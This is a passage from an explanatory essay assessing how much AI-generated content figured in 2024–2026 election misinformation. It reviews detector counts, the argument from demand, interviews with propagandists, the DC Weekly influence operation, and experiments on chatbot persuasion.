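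The text figure of 1.37 percent is even less certain. Given its F1 score, the detector could have wrongly flagged 1.4 percent of human-written posts, and those errors alone would account for the entire figure.

### Many images, few views

The Canadian team also checked the view counts of the X posts six months later. Posts with AI images made up 7.9 percent of the posts collected from X but received 0.52 percent of the views. The average AI post had about one sixteenth as many views as the average post without an AI image. Posts the researchers classed as politically harmful received 0.12 percent of all views.

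Livernoche and colleagues use "deepfake" for any image their detector flagged, and just under half of these were harmless political jokes and illustrations or had nothing to do with politics. Many of the non-political images were simple logo edits or overlays, which hardly anyone would call deepfakes. The accounts that posted the most AI images mostly had small followings, which helps explain the low number of views. Moderation probably doesn't explain it, since posts with and without AI images had disappeared at similar rates, about 13 or 14 percent.

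Realistic images that imitated news photographs were an exception. They were uncommon but received more views than most other political categories. Detectors are also most likely to miss this kind of fake, and the detector used here missed more than a fifth of the fakes in its test. Views of a popular fake that it missed would have been counted as views of ordinary posts, so 0.52 percent may be too low.

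AI images had low reach in Canada, but among posts with Community Notes, AI posts had more impressions than other misleading posts. The samples differ, because users tend to write notes on posts that are already spreading, while the Canadian data include thousands of pictures that hardly anyone saw. AI images can get few views on average and still include some of the most viewed posts. *The spread of synthetic media on X* (2024) uses notes to identify 556 posts with AI images or videos on X between December 2022 and September 2023. Together they had more than 1.5 billion views, an average of about 2.7 million each. The pattern seems to have recurred in the Dutch election of October 2025, where researchers found relatively little AI content, but some deepfake posts drew 23 times as much engagement as standard political posts, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026).

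## Kapoor and Narayanan's 78 cases and the argument from demand

The counts do not explain why so little of the 2024 election misinformation was made with AI. The best-known explanation comes from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton University, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in December 2024. They argue that people's demand for misinformation, rather than the cost of making it, limits its effect. If so, a technology that mainly lowers that cost changes little.

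### Sorting the 78 cases

The cases came from the WIRED AI Elections Project, in which the magazine collected known uses of AI to make political content during the 2024 elections around the world. Kapoor and Narayanan judged whether the people behind each of the 78 entries had meant to deceive. They counted a fake recording of a candidate as deceptive, but not parody, a chatbot's wrong answer to a voter's question, or a campaign's open use of AI to translate a speech.

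Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they apparently aimed to improve the material rather than mislead anyone. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed his remarks and used an AI clone of it to read them to voters. In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation.

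The introduction originally said that most of the uses were not deceptive. Kapoor and Narayanan later corrected this, since 39 of 78 is half. The non-deceptive uses are a majority only if four entries in which scammers used deepfakes of politicians to get money are excluded (39 of 74, or 53 percent). The difference matters little. They also noticed that WIRED had listed a video with a hired actor as AI-generated. If they had classed that video as deceptive, dropping it would also have produced a majority (39 of 77).

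A more important limitation is that AI can spread misinformation without anyone intending it to, as when a chatbot gives a voter the wrong polling date. Some of the 39 "non-deceptive" entries may therefore still have misled people. Like CETaS's lists, the database also can't be used to calculate AI's share of misinformation. For that, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the News Literacy Project and on fact-checkers in India and Bangladesh, who found between seven and more than twenty times as many cheap fakes as AI fakes.

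### What the fakes would have cost without AI

For each of the 39 deceptive items, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of hiring someone, such as a Photoshop expert, video editor or voice actor, to make something similar. No estimate was more than a few hundred dollars. At $300 each, all 39 would have cost less than $12,000, a small sum for a presidential campaign.

One of their two main examples is Trump's post suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. It mixed AI-generated women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts with two real photos of a Trump supporter who was also a Swift fan. It also included a poster of Swift endorsing him, which someone may have made with AI or ordinary editing software. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that anyone could have added an endorsement to an existing photo of Swift, and that a campaign could have handed out free T-shirts at a rally.

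Editing the photograph is a fair substitute for AI, since it takes a few minutes and basic skills. Staging the T-shirt pictures is a poor one, because it would have required a rally, a box of shirts, a photographer and women willing to pose. That is easy enough for a campaign but not for a supporter at home. The staged pictures would also have been less false, because they would have shown real women at a Trump rally. AI saved a good deal of organising and some money, but the pictures reached much of their audience through Trump's own account, which had nothing to do with AI.

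Their other example is the New Hampshire robocall in Biden's voice. They argue that a voice impersonator could have made it about as easily, because it played the same recording to everyone. That is probably right about cost and quality, but the organiser would have had to find a good impersonator willing to help discourage people from voting, and that person might have refused or told someone. The comparison also works only for a fixed recording, because an AI voice could answer questions from thousands of voters at once and an impersonator could not.

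Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the call had much effect, because they think voters would have had to believe that the president was personally phoning them. But voters only had to believe that it was a recorded campaign message, which American politicians often make. Their point about deterrence is more convincing. The Federal Communications Commission fined the perpetrator $6 million, and it enforces its robocall rules whether or not a caller uses AI.

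The estimates are therefore more convincing about money than about speed or skill. When Schneier (2025) recommended the essay in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, a reader similarly objected that something can be cheap to make without AI but still take much more work, and that removing the work may lead more people to make it.

### The argument, step by step

The cost estimates support only the opening step of the argument from demand, which can be set out in four steps:

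1. False content is already cheap and plentiful.
2. People's attention is limited, so new content competes with everything else they could look at.
3. People seek out and share what fits their views. Those who agree with a message will accept a crude fake, and those who disagree are very hard to convince even with a good one.
4. Cheaper production therefore adds little, and a small group of partisans who already consume a lot of misinformation will see most of the extra material.

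This would explain why people can pass off video game footage as real events. Schneier adds that people often share a picture to show which side they are on, so they may not care much whether it is true. CETaS also found that people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with them, which fits this explanation.

Kapoor and Narayanan think the argument may apply best to close races in polarised countries, where the main parties are about equally good at reaching voters and have already met the demand for misinformation. It may be less reliable for a local election that few people follow, or for a contest in which only one side has money. They also point out that people predicted waves of AI misinformation after OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and Meta released LLaMA in 2023, and were wrong both times. That is a good reason to be sceptical of such predictions, but those tools were much less capable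 than today's.

The argument is about how much misinformation people consume, not how much of it involves AI. If AI makes fakes even slightly easier to produce, propagandists might switch to it without people consuming more misinformation. A low AI share in 2024 is therefore weaker support for the argument than it seems, and the higher shares that European fact-checkers reported in 2026 do not refute it.

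In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) expect AI to replace some crude fakes, now that a polished one takes minutes to make. They consider it an open question whether polished fakes will persuade more people.

### Simon and Altay's evidence

Simon and Altay also give the fullest version of the argument from demand. They write that more misinformation can have more effect only if supply is short or existing material doesn't meet demand, and they see little sign of either. People with unfavourable views of vaccines, for example, are much more likely than others to visit vaccine-sceptical websites. A review they cite found that exposure to false and inflammatory content was low overall and concentrated in a fringe with strong reasons to look for it. They also argue that the source of content matters more than its quality. A poor phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than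 a sharp one from an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it.

Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence on persuasion comes mostly from conventional campaigning. One analysis combined 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. Another study exposed about 1.7 million persuadable voters to an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal impact. This is strong evidence that mass persuasion is difficult, but it is less informative about chatbots, which, unlike ads, can respond to what a voter says.

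For 2024, they cite a study of WhatsApp in India, in which fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral messages, about 1 percent, contained AI-generated content. The total includes both true and false messages, so this isn't a share of misinformation. The fact-checking organisation Logically Facts calculated such a share, and found AI in 1.35 percent of its 1,695 fact-checks.

Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtle ones. They also accept that AI content could matter more where voters have little other information.

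### Undetected fakes and real evidence called fake

WIRED, like CETaS, could list only the uses of AI that somebody had noticed. A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, who claimed to be a WIRED contributor, complained that they had drawn a sweeping conclusion from a tiny sample. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that WIRED's database may have many missing entries, but replied that other trackers are similar in size. The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, listed 133 deepfakes from September 2023 onwards. The similarity is only mildly reassuring, because trackers that depend on public reports tend to miss the same things. The WhatsApp study is better evidence because its researchers started from messages rather than news stories, although they too could have overlooked a convincing fake.

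Kapoor and Narayanan also leave out the liar's dividend, the advantage of dismissing genuine evidence as an AI fake, though they call it a real danger. Counts of AI-generated items don't include such dismissals, like the claims that genuine images of the crowds at Harris's rallies were AI fakes. Simon and Altay respond that politicians have always denied embarrassing evidence, and that whether supporters accept the denial depends mainly on whether they trust the politician. In effect, this applies the argument from demand to denials. They cite limited evidence that the tactic can work, but no systematic research showing that it has changed a major political narrative. They may be right that AI adds only a little here, but the tactic doesn't depend on AI making up a large share of misinformation, because people need only know that deepfakes exist for the excuse to be available.

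### Reputation and the law

In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) explain the shortage of deceptive deepfakes differently. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections. They spoke to fact-checkers, journalists and officials in both countries, and in India also to influencers, political consultants and others who made online content.

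The Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, with watermarks or a deliberately cartoonish style, because they feared prosecution or losing their reputation. The owner of a successful Instagram page said he would not get work again if people caught him doing something shady. Creators also thought they lost little by being open about using AI. A consultant who had made an openly artificial picture of a candidate said people who understood its message did not care whether it was real.

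Daepp and colleagues present this as a challenge to Kapoor and Narayanan, who treat distribution as the main bottleneck. In India, well-funded campaigns could get around this bottleneck by hiring influencers, messaging voters directly or paying content farms, which build up online audiences and sell access to them. But the two explanations overlap. The interviews also suggest that a deceptive fake succeeds only if it fits what people already find plausible, which is close to saying there must be demand for it.

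The two explanations differ more in what they imply about anonymous and foreign propagandists. The argument from demand gives no reason to expect anonymous propagandists to behave differently from campaigns. Daepp and colleagues' explanation does, because fear of a ruined career or an Indian court won't stop someone who can delete an account and open another. This may be why AI scams and sexual deepfakes spread widely while political deepfakes remained fairly rare, since scammers are already breaking the law and have no reputation to protect. However, Daepp and colleagues interviewed no creators in Taiwan, and people who discuss their work with researchers may exaggerate their scruples.

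### Does cheaper production help propagandists?

At a few hundred dollars each, one fake is cheap but thousands are expensive. During the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at its height and employed 400 people to do so, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. At $300 an item, that rate would cost more than $15 million a year, which a government can afford but most other groups can't.

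The best field evidence on what AI changes comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site that was part of a Russian influence operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected the 22,889 articles the site published from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied articles from other outlets with few changes. They then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them, and sometimes accidentally published the model's notes on its instructions, which included favouring Republicans and sounding cynical about NATO.

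Daily output rose to 2.4 times its previous level. Wack and colleagues used a busy earlier period as the baseline, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch and including them would have exaggerated the increase. The articles also covered a wider range of topics. The researchers then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the switch. Both sets persuaded readers, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible.

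This result complicates the claim that false content was already easy to produce. Copying an article takes almost no effort, yet the operators still found AI worth using, presumably because it let them take stories from mainstream outlets, give them a political slant and hide where they came from. They may have made other changes at the same time, so AI may not account for the whole increase. The study also measured output rather than readership. The operation's most successful stories were inventions, such as the claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people repeated on social media. The rewritten articles probably served mainly to make the site look real. The amount of attention people gave to false stories could therefore have stayed limited even as production more than doubled.

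Covert text may be a more serious problem for the argument. Propagandists have long posted the same message from many accounts to make it look popular. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* gives the #StopTheSteal campaign as an example. Identical posts are easy to spot, but AI can reword them, a technique researchers call AIPasta. An Indian influencer told Daepp and colleagues that ChatGPT supplied enough different captions to get a hashtag trending without it looking like paid spam. AIPasta is text, so a list of deepfakes would miss it. AI makes content easier to produce, and if AIPasta works, AI also makes attention easier to get, which Kapoor and Narayanan deny. So far the field evidence that it works is mostly interviews, and Meta reported only incremental gains among the covert networks it monitored in 2024.

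### Can AI persuade people who disagree?

Experiments with chatbots test the claim that people are very hard to convince of things they don't already believe. In one by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, American voters talked with a chatbot that supported either Trump or Harris. Likely Harris voters moved 2.3 points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, according to Polskie Radio. These effects are small, but about four times as large as those of video ads in earlier elections. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so it is unclear how well the result would apply to a real campaign.

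Newer models are more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters, on British policy questions. Among people who initially opposed their assigned position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

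Changing someone's mind about a policy is different from making them believe a falsehood. In the 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell which were which, although Simon and Altay suggest that chatbots may persuade best when the facts support them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had already found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. People also do not seem to discount an argument because a machine wrote it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, political messages were about as persuasive with an AI label as without one. Together, these results contradict the idea that technology makes no difference to people who disagree.

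They weaken the claim about attention less. The conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes and took place as part of a survey. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with conventional campaigning, including the cost of reaching voters. But they found conventional methods much easier to use on a large scale. Their chatbots, from late 2024 and early 2025, were only about as persuasive as campaign ads, so the price may well have fallen since. Campaigns still have difficulty getting voters to talk to their chatbots, but the companies that run general-purpose chatbots already have the attention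 of hundreds of millions of people who use them every week, sometimes to discuss politics.
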